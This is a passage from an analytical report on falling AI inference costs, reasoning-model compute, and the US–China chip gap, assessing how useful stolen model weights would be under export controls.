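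The rate of decline also varies with the benchmark score. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. This is probably the same pattern that Roodman and Bye found, since the highest scores were also the newest. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, the fall on GPQA Diamond shrank to 1.2-fold a year, and the interval around that estimate included a price rise.

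### Why the estimates differ

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was much higher, at 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI measured the price per token, but newer models, especially reasoning models, often write more tokens per answer. If the price per token falls 20-fold and the new model writes four times as many tokens, the price of an answer falls only 5-fold. The two later studies avoid this problem by measuring the cost of the answers.

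Gundlach and colleagues give two further reasons for their lower figure. Their data start in April 2024 and miss the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI's earlier study, so a few outliers affect their result less.

The gap between 13-fold and 5- to 10-fold is less serious. Roodman and Bye included models from 2026 and used different benchmarks. They also let the rate of price decline change with the time since a level of performance was first reached, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' main equation assumes one constant rate for all scores. On mathematics, where the studies are most comparable, Roodman and Bye's estimate of 16- to 19-fold is well within Gundlach and colleagues' interval of 5.3- to 25.9-fold.

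All three studies measure prices, which can fall for reasons other than falling costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that investors subsidize prices by covering large losses at AI companies. A constant subsidy would not affect the rate of decline, but a growing one would make the technology appear to improve faster than it does.

The evidence is also thin for the work a thief might want most. Roodman and Bye's benchmarks consist of questions and games. Gundlach and colleagues included a test of fixing real software, but the interval for that estimate is so wide that the price of a given score might have risen. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article argued that the cost of finished work also includes failed attempts and human checking, and expected that cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

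### The price of one model over time

The price of a single model over time is a poor guide to its fixed-weights cost, because developers of closed models almost never change token prices after release. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in their data. A developer that learns to serve a model more cheaply can keep the savings or pass them on by releasing a cheaper model.

Prices of open-weight models change more, and sometimes rise when the cheapest hosts stop offering an old model. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably excluded these increases, since a host's decision to drop a model doesn't make the model harder to run.

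Differences in speed make prices even harder to compare. When Patel and colleagues compared hosts in February 2026, Crusoe's version of DeepSeek-R1 ran at 36 tokens per second per user. Nebius charged $6 per million output tokens for a 4-bit version that ran at 167 tokens per second, which was 11% more than Crusoe's price for over four times the speed. Anthropic charged 6 to 12 times as much to run Claude Opus 4.6 about 2.5 times as fast. Such differences can easily hide a modest yearly fall in serving costs.

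### The output of one model on one chip

Throughput on fixed hardware is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on margins, subsidies or the price of chips. Two benchmarks track it, InferenceX and MLPerf. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, known as InferenceMAX until early 2026, and repeats its tests as serving software improves. The current version also includes long, multi-turn coding sessions, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. Companies submit results to MLPerf in periodic rounds. MLPerf's offline test measures output when all requests are available at once, and its server test adds limits on response time.

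Nvidia compared results for its GB300 from two MLPerf rounds six months apart, the second in April 2026. The cloud company Lambda made a similar comparison for a small model on the B200. The H200 result in the table comes from Patel and colleagues. The last column shows what each gain would be over a full year at the same pace.

| Model and chip | Test | Period | Rise in throughput | Yearly rate |
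|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 on GB300 | MLPerf server | 6 months | 2.77-fold | 7.7-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1 on GB300 | MLPerf offline | 6 months | 1.68-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Llama 3.1 405B on GB300 | MLPerf server | 6 months | 1.52-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Llama 3.1 405B on GB300 | MLPerf offline | 6 months | 1.21-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Llama 3.1 8B on B200 | MLPerf | 6 months | Up to 1.09-fold | Up to 1.2-fold |
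| DeepSeek-R1 on H200 | InferenceX | 4 months | None | None |

The gains for DeepSeek-R1 came from faster low-level code and from spreading attention work more evenly across the chips. They are the largest in the table, probably because the GB300 was new in the first round and its software did not yet make full use of the hardware. The offline results are the better guide for an operator with few chips, who would accept slow answers in return for more output.

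Most of the improvement comes soon after a new model or chip appears. Shan and colleagues found that throughput for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the B300 tripled in less than a week. According to Nvidia, software cut the cost per token of OpenAI's gpt-oss on the B200 fivefold in two months. But engineers can't repeat such gains indefinitely, because the chip's memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed limit its throughput. Patel and colleagues say the H200's result was flat because its software was already close to the theoretical peak for that test. Over the same four months, DeepSeek-R1's throughput on the newer B200 doubled at some speeds.

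The large early gains would matter less to a thief than they seem to, because an owner normally tunes its serving software before or soon after it releases a model. Those gains would only bring the thief closer to what the owner could already do.

Software progress can also widen the gap between old and new chips. In the earlier MLPerf round, the GB300 produced 4.7 times as many tokens per chip as the H200 on the offline DeepSeek-R1 test, according to Nvidia. If the H200's throughput did not change over the next six months, as the InferenceX result suggests, the GB300's advantage grew to 7.8 times without any change to the hardware. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H200, so a holder of H20s would probably gain little from further tuning of a model that engineers already know well.

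### How much of the fall a holder can capture

These measurements allow a rough division of the 5.3-fold yearly fall in price on GPQA Diamond. The division assumes that better serving software raises throughput 1.5-fold a year. That is the offline rate for Llama 3.1 405B, and it lies between the H200's zero gain and DeepSeek-R1's 2.8-fold gain. Dividing the 3.2-fold algorithmic part by 1.5 leaves about 2.1-fold for new models. Comparing all models with open-weight ones gives 1.15-fold for thinner margins. The four factors multiply to about 5.3.

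| Source of the fall | Yearly factor | What a holder of fixed weights gets |
|---|---|---|
| Better serving software | 1.5 | Mostly free, after adapting it to the model |
| New and more efficient models | 2.1 | Nothing, unless it trains, distills, steals or downloads one |
| Better and cheaper chips | 1.43 | Only what it can buy despite the controls |
| Thinner margins | 1.15 | Nothing, because it pays no markup on its own model |

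The split between software and new models is the least certain, because the throughput tests cover a later period than the price data, and mostly newer chips. If serving software improved twofold a year, new models would account for a factor of only 1.6. On the mathematics test, thinner margins would account for a factor of 2.5, far more than on GPQA Diamond. The margin estimates are also partly guesswork, since closed and open models may improve at different rates for technical reasons.

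The largest factor in the table requires a different model. Someone holding stolen weights can pay to reproduce some of it by distillation. In the earlier example, making a 10-billion-parameter student took a thousand H20s about three days. A state could afford that, but it would help only if the student was good enough for the work. The holder can also download an open-weight model that has reached the same level, but then the stolen weights no longer matter.

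Export controls mainly affect the chip factor. They can't stop Chinese chips from improving, and they don't restrict most serving software, since anyone can use vLLM and SGLang. But the GB300 results show that some of the gain from new software depends on having new chips, so the controls also withhold part of that gain. The table's 1.5-fold estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for someone with H20s and a model that already runs well.

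A holder who keeps the same weights and chips gains only 1.5-fold a year, far below the headline rate of 13-fold. Over two years, the price falls 169-fold at the headline rate, while the stolen model's output rises 2.3-fold, or fourfold if the gain were a steady twofold a year. Retrofits such as 4-bit weights or a smaller cache can add one-time savings. With only the 1.5-fold yearly gain from software, the intelligence agency that needs five times as much output would have to wait about four years, compared with less than eight months at the headline rate.

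## Reasoning models and the rising compute used per task

The price of repeating an old result has fallen, but developers have achieved new results partly by using more compute on each task. A reasoning model writes out many steps of reasoning before its answer, and an agent may run for hours. This reduces the savings from cheaper tokens, because a chip that spends ten times as long on each task completes a tenth as many.

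### How extra computing improves results

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so the simplest way to give it more compute is to let it write more tokens before it answers. It can then split a problem into steps, check them and start again after a mistake. OpenAI's o1 introduced this approach to the public in 2024. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised its score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Its successor, o3, could cost about $3,000 per task on a set of abstract puzzles.

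Longer reasoning eventually stops helping. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open 32-billion-parameter models on 60 AIME problems, with token limits from 500 to 16,000. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. These models are small and fairly old, and newer ones can benefit from far more tokens.

A model can also attempt the same task many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

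> chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. But the extra attempts only help if something can pick out a correct one. In programming and hacking, software can often test each attempt automatically. Elsewhere, the usual methods are to take the most common answer or have another model score the answers. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, cites research by Bradley Brown and colleagues in which these methods stopped improving results after several hundred attempts, while the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising much longer.

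Even with a reliable test, additional tries bring diminishing returns. METR cites figures showing that AlphaCode, an early programming model, solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

Agents reason at length, act, look at the result and try something else, sometimes for hours. Some products also divide a job among several agents. Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* describes a mode of OpenAI's Codex that splits one coding task among several sub-agents working in parallel.

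### A current curve and where it flattens

OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of its current GPT-6.2 Astra, at five levels of reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists these scores on the current version of its Intelligence Index:

| Effort | Score | Gain over the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | |
| Medium | 52 | 9 |
| High | 55 | 3 |
| Extra high | 55 | 0 |
| Maximum | 57 | 2 |

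According to Artificial Analysis, the average task costs $1.42 and takes 3.6 minutes at low effort, compared with $6.24 and 22.2 minutes at maximum. Raising effort from low to high brings 12 of the 14 points gained at maximum, and gains slow after that. Dubach found a similar slowdown after the high setting for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If cost is proportional to chip time, a fixed stock of chips could do 4.4 times as many tasks at low effort as at maximum.

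The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. The budgets count the text a model reads as well as what it writes. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Benchmark | Usual budget, up to | Raised budget | Average gain |
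|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

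The gains on software were small partly because the budget increases were small. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

These gains are also somewhat inflated, because McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit many answers and counted a task as solved if any of them was right. In half of the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A thief can't check the answers to most questions but can tell whether a hacking attempt worked. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

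### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. It covers 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, and finds a power law:

> tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

Under AISI's formula, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. AISI also gives rough totals of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These totals rise much faster than the formula predicts, so they are at best order-of-magnitude estimates for different kinds of tasks.

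More tokens still make a large difference on long tasks. AISI estimated that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. In one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

So the number of agents that a stock of chips can run is a poor measure of how much work they get done. The intelligence agency in the earlier example might have enough chips to run 20,000 agents, but each one could still need days to finish a hard job.

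### Ord's argument about stolen weights

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that this shift makes stolen weights less valuable. He considers a world in which pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, stays at about the level of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times as much inference on each task. Someone who steals the model saves the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which has been falling about fourfold a year, but still has to pay for inference with every use. At the scale on which leading companies run their models, inference would make up most of the total cost.

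Ord suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computing, counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

> effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

In older research, ten times as much inference compute was often equivalent to 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute, or roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude on average. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training, or about 25 times as much. This rate can't hold everywhere, as HealthBench shows, and Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau that no amount of inference can overcome.

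The same hundredfold increase in compute per task means that a given stock of chips can run only 1% as many copies at the same speed. A developer that could have run a million copies can run 10,000, or a million that each take 100 times as long. The agency's 20,000 agents would do only as much work as 200 could before the increase.

Ord's comparison slightly overstates the advantage of improving a model by pre-training alone, because the improved model would also cost more to run. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. Under this rule, 25 times as much pre-training would make the model about five times as large, and the agency could run about 4,000 copies of it. Reaching the same level through inference would then reduce the agency's capacity 20-fold instead of 100-fold, which is still a large loss.

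The argument supports chip controls because it makes chips more important and the stolen file less important. But the owner also runs only 1% as many copies, so the compute gap doesn't change. The argument also matters less to someone with a few important tasks. Ord points out that users can choose how much inference each task gets, perhaps 1,000 times the normal amount for a deep mathematical problem and no extra for an easy one. An agency with few chips could run a handful of attacks at maximum effort and use little compute for everything else.

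Ord's scenario also assumed that pre-training would stall. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he said pre-training would still bring some gains, and he expected AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027 on instead of in 2026. If the stolen model has had much more pre-training than GPT-4, the thief avoids a much larger training bill.

### Does the cost burden last?

Ord later extended the argument to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces what worked. He estimated that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference, and that reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. Users would therefore keep paying for the gains each time they run a task.

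In its reply, Epoch AI agrees that the cost can be large at first but doubts that it will stay so, because the price of reaching a given level of performance falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If a job costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it, a tenfold yearly fall would cut the price to $500 after two years. Epoch AI also thinks the 10,000-fold figure rests on too little data, since Ord read it off a few points on charts without numbered axes.

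In Epoch AI's main example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold per year. Epoch AI adds that the decline might slow, because very small models may never become good agents, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models.

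This is a good reply to the worry that AI will stay too expensive for ordinary users, but a weaker one to Ord's point about theft. The saving in the example came from replacing o4-mini with GPT-5.2, so someone who had stolen o4-mini would still need about 43 million tokens.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that an AI agent's cost per task can rise simply because it now does larger tasks. If a new model uses 50 times as many tokens on a job that would take a person 50 times as long, it is no less efficient. It therefore proposes measuring an agent's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025, by that measure, did not come from using more inference. One likely exception was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

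AISI's power law supports this objection, because the tokens needed for a task grow no faster than the time a person would take to do it, at least for the cheapest successful runs. The agency could therefore finish fewer tasks without getting less work done. But the objection applies only when tasks get larger, so it can't explain a rising cost of answering the same questions.

### Training models to use fewer tokens

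Developers can also train a model to reach the same answer with less working. Ord describes an early example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which played 25,000 games against itself, using its neural network thousands of times to search through possible moves. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that it could find some of them without searching. The improved network made the next search better, and DeepMind repeated the cycle many times.

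Language models can learn from their own long workings in a similar way. Recent models from OpenAI do use fewer tokens:

- OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-5.6 to do more with each token. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age*, GPT-5.6 Sol uses 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model on a set of coding tests.
- GPT-6 Astra then used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, according to Artificial Analysis. On the broader Intelligence Index, it wrote 27,000 tokens per task, compared with 78,000 for Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score.
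- In simulated computer-use tasks, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.
- GPT-6.2 Astra reduced token use by another 22%, according to Leiphone's *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra*.

The trend is not universal. Claude Opus 4.6 used about 58 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index in February 2026, twice as many as Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on tasks they could solve and found that newer ones used fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more often, but AISI adds that they did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of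 tasks.

Token counts can also overstate the saving in chip time, because a larger model may need fewer tokens but more compute for each. GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, but OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token, so each task cost about 60% more.

Someone who steals a concise model gets this saving with the weights. At the earlier rate of 35 billion tokens a day, the agency's agents could do about 1.3 million tasks a day if each took 27,000 tokens, but about 450,000 if each took 78,000. Someone with an older, wordier model could train it to write less, as LMSYS did with a smaller model, but would have to make sure it still solved the hardest tasks.

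### The rising cost of the best models

Gundlach and colleagues measured what it cost to run the best available model on three benchmarks. The cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year up to November 2025, while the price of reaching a fixed score fell.

Redwood Research's objection doesn't apply here, because the questions stayed the same. Larger models and longer reasoning account for the rise, though higher profit margins on the newest models may also contribute. The range is wide partly because only seven models ever held the record on GPQA Diamond, and only five on each of the other two benchmarks.

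Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much progress came with higher spending. Among models that offered good value for their time, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast after controlling for cost. Spending mattered much less in mathematics and software. Among the seven record holders alone, controlling for cost did not change the GPQA Diamond trend, but seven models are too few to separate the effects of cost and time.

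The cost of running leading models has both risen and fallen in 2026. When Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on the Intelligence Index in February, running the full set of tests cost $2,486, only 8% more than with GPT-5.2. In September, GPT-6 Astra matched the top score at less than half the cost per task, but only those who can use the newer model benefit.

For anyone trying to keep up with the best models on a fixed stock of chips, the trend up to 2025 was even worse than prices suggest. Dollar prices include the benefit of cheaper chips, which Gundlach and colleagues put at a factor of 1.43 a year. Someone who stole the best model every year and ran it on the same chips would miss that benefit. If prices were proportional to chip time, the number of questions those chips could answer would have fallen by a factor of 4 to 26 each year.

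An intelligence agency doesn't need the newest models if an older one is good enough for its work. Its cost per task then stays the same or falls slowly as software improves. Rising frontier costs hurt it only if its targets use newer models to defend themselves, or if it wants to do tasks that the older model can't.

### Why reasoning made the H20 more important

Inference also helps developers build better models, which is part of the case against selling inference chips to China. In April 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the US government to block orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20s, worth about $16 billion. The institute estimated that the orders would more than double China's stock of H20s.

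When the United States designed its chip controls, inference played a small part in developing frontier models, so the rules focused on the chips best for training. IFP argued that reasoning models had changed this in three ways. Developers use inference to generate synthetic training data. They also need it for reinforcement learning, because the model must attempt each problem many times. After training, the finished model uses more inference to give better answers.

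IFP based its case partly on the claim that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. That is true only when memory limits speed, and the H20 did much worse on real servers. Generating training data is probably a poor fit for the H20, because nobody is waiting for the answers, so operators can use very large batches, where arithmetic speed matters most.

Even so, 1.3 million H20s could produce about 40 trillion tokens a day if half of them each generated 714 tokens per second, the rate Ant Group achieved with DeepSeek-R1, and the rest processed prompts. DeepSeek-V3's original training data was about 15 trillion tokens. Most of the generated text would be useless for training, and the buyers would also need many of the chips to serve customers, but IFP's conclusion doesn't depend on the H20 being faster than the H100.

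This use of inference also weakens Ord's argument about theft. When a developer uses inference to create training data or to run reinforcement learning, the results end up in the weights, so a thief who steals the weights gets those results without repeating that computation. Ord treats this as a separate scenario with more ambiguous effects. The thief would need large amounts of inference only if they wanted to improve the model further, and a large stock of H20s would be valuable for that.

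Soon after IFP published its case, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the H20 exports violated existing supercomputer restrictions. For the longer term, IFP proposed limiting memory bandwidth, or restricting any AI chip packaged with the fast memory that the United States already controls when sold separately. The United States has since loosened its controls by reviewing orders for the stronger H200 case by case.

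## The size of the hardware gap and where it is heading

The United States has several times as much AI compute as China, but published estimates of the gap range from about sixfold to nearly 200-fold because they count different things. The largest estimates compare the chips that two companies make in a year, while the smallest compare all the chips each country can use, including older, rented and smuggled ones. The broader count is a better guide to how much AI a country can serve to users.

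### Rhodium Group's projections to 2030

The research firm Rhodium Group published the most recent broad count, *Recursive Self-Denial*, on December 2. The firm divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies, and projects this ratio under two policies. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. Under robust enforcement, the United States restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws H200 export licenses.

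| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold (the peak) | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Robust enforcement | 12-fold, up from 6-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

If the American total is the same under both policies, Chinese companies would have about 40% less compute in 2027 under enforcement than under the transactional policy. Much of China's usable compute therefore depends on American decisions.

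By 2030, the size of the gap depends about as much on Chinese production as on American policy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's own chip industry. In the extreme case, enforcement would lead to fast growth in Chinese chip production and a transactional policy would lead to slow growth, so the gap would be fivefold either way. However, Rhodium Group expects US policy to end up somewhere between the two, and Beijing to pursue self-reliance anyway.

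These ratios describe countries, and the gap between a thief and the model's owner could be quite different.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

In May, Anthropic cited an analysis that estimated Huawei's aggregate compute output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, or gaps of 25-fold and 50-fold. The figures match those in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls. McGuire multiplied estimates of each company's chip production by the arithmetic speeds listed in its public roadmap.

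The 4% and 2% figures come from McGuire's high case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, assumptions McGuire calls very aggressive. The median case has half as many chips and gives under 3% and 1%. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, therefore cited the figures more favorable to Huawei.

Later estimates by Epoch AI support the higher figure for 2026. They put Huawei's production at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, and Nvidia's at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's share is just under 4%, and at most 6% given the uncertainty.

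Huawei can't easily repeat even this, because many of its chips contain foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need for decode. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips by where their memory comes from:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, for prefill | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
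| Ascend 950DT, for decode | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT, for decode | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia would outproduce it nearly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. Including the 950PR, which needs no HBM, would reduce the 2026 gap to about 46-fold.

Arithmetic speed also understates what Huawei's chips can do in decode. Measured by the memory bandwidths in the table, Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to about 1.15 million H100s, and the gap with Nvidia is about 18-fold instead of 26-fold.

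None of these figures is a complete comparison of the two countries. Google and Amazon make AI chips too, as do Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia also sells many of its chips outside the United States.

### How fast could Chinese production grow?

The best evidence for faster growth is the expansion of Chinese memory production. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s, or 14 to 20 times its 2026 output.

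The chips should improve as well. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in late 2028, with four times the arithmetic speed of the 950 and 14.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 4 for the 950DT. It also plans to connect 8,192 Ascend 950s in one system, which could suit large mixture-of-experts models because the messages between chips are small. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements needed to judge how well this would work.

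Software for the chips is also improving. DeepSeek once had to abandon an attempt to train a model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers helping. According to 钛媒体's *deepseek为什么要在此时拥抱华为？*, the company released programming tools and libraries for Ascend this fall, with a counterpart for each component it had already published for Nvidia chips. This should make it easier for other Chinese companies to switch to Ascend.

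Even in the optimistic case, Huawei's output only roughly doubles every year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's to do the same until 2028, when it would approach the equivalent of 100 million H100s. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would still be equivalent to about a million H100s, so to match the optimistic case it would have to grow at least twelvefold over the following two years. If Huawei managed this while Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level, Nvidia would still make about seven times as much.

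Rhodium Group estimates a fivefold gap if export controls are enforced and Chinese growth is fast, which seems favorable to China compared with these numbers. But its estimate includes every Chinese chipmaker and, for the United States, only the compute installed there.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies have much more compute than Huawei's current output suggests because they get a lot of it elsewhere. Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about three million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC. RAND estimated that these dies gave China as much computing power as about a million H100s.

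Chips rented abroad provide another large share of China's computing power, equivalent to about a million H100s this year, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which cites the South China Morning Post. That is more than Huawei's 2026 output. The article, written in October before the new rule on remote access, gave a projection of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Smuggling is harder to measure. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing a total of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

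Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from public trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

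Legal imports could matter even more. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce itself in any single year before 2028 or 2029.

Someone with stolen weights can't use all of these sources equally well. Running a secret copy of an American model in a foreign company's data center would risk exposing the theft, so a careful thief would probably rely on chips inside China. An estimate that includes rented chips therefore understates the gap for such a thief.

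### The November rule on remote access

Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not import. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was studying these rentals in August, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to them. Under a new rule that took effect on November 19, Morrison Foerster explains, exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation), or about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February,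 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The same threshold applies to training and serving, but it will probably restrict training more. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of closely connected chips. Serving can be split among separate groups of chips, and the smallest balanced version of DeepSeek's 2025 system had about 250 H800s, which are as fast at arithmetic as H100s. Three such groups would fit under the threshold. DeepSeek's entire service at the time used an average of 1,814 chips, so three data centers could have run it without a license if they did not share work. Newer models and larger services would need many more sites, and operators would have to find chips for each one in a tighter market.

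Developers that publish their weights have another way around the limit. As Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, American infrastructure already helps Chinese models spread. When a foreign company hosts one of these models for its own customers, it isn't providing compute to a Chinese company, so the new restriction on remote access probably doesn't apply. A thief could use this route only by publishing the stolen model's weights.

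The first reported effects are mostly on training. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu (Z.AI) planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but has not done so, partly because American developers have become better at preventing distillation. A source told The Business Times that the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

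Serving could suffer indirectly. A company that loses its training chips abroad may use some of its chips in China for training instead, which would leave fewer to serve users.

### Shortages at Chinese developers

Several Chinese developers have already run short of serving capacity, even though they own their models' weights and employ some of the world's most skilled engineers at serving models at low cost. Someone who stole a model's weights would be unlikely to do better with the same chips.

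Zhipu, which had capped new sign-ups for its coding service, reopened subscriptions on July 31 as it expanded its infrastructure, according to 吕's *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅* (2026). It has also built a gigawatt-scale data center that uses only Chinese chips. TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company was adding more than 50,000 Chinese chips, and that nearly 7 million people had registered to use its models through its API, about 2 million more than in early July. The added hardware apparently helped Zhipu serve more users when efficient software had not been enough.

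Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July because demand for Kimi K3 exceeded its compute, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). In November, Bloomberg reported on documents that show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers in China with banned Nvidia B300 chips. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) notes that Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if the documents are genuine, they don't show whether Moonshot wanted the servers for training or serving.

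DeepSeek's problems are the most surprising because its models are so cheap to run. On October 15, a weekday, its service failed for nearly five hours, and the company later compensated users, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Offers Compensation After Nearly Five-Hour Outage*. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek崩了3小时仍未修复，年内已发生多次故障* that this was one of at least ten large failures this year. Some analysts blamed a lack of compute, but DeepSeek had not explained the cause, and software faults can also take a service down.

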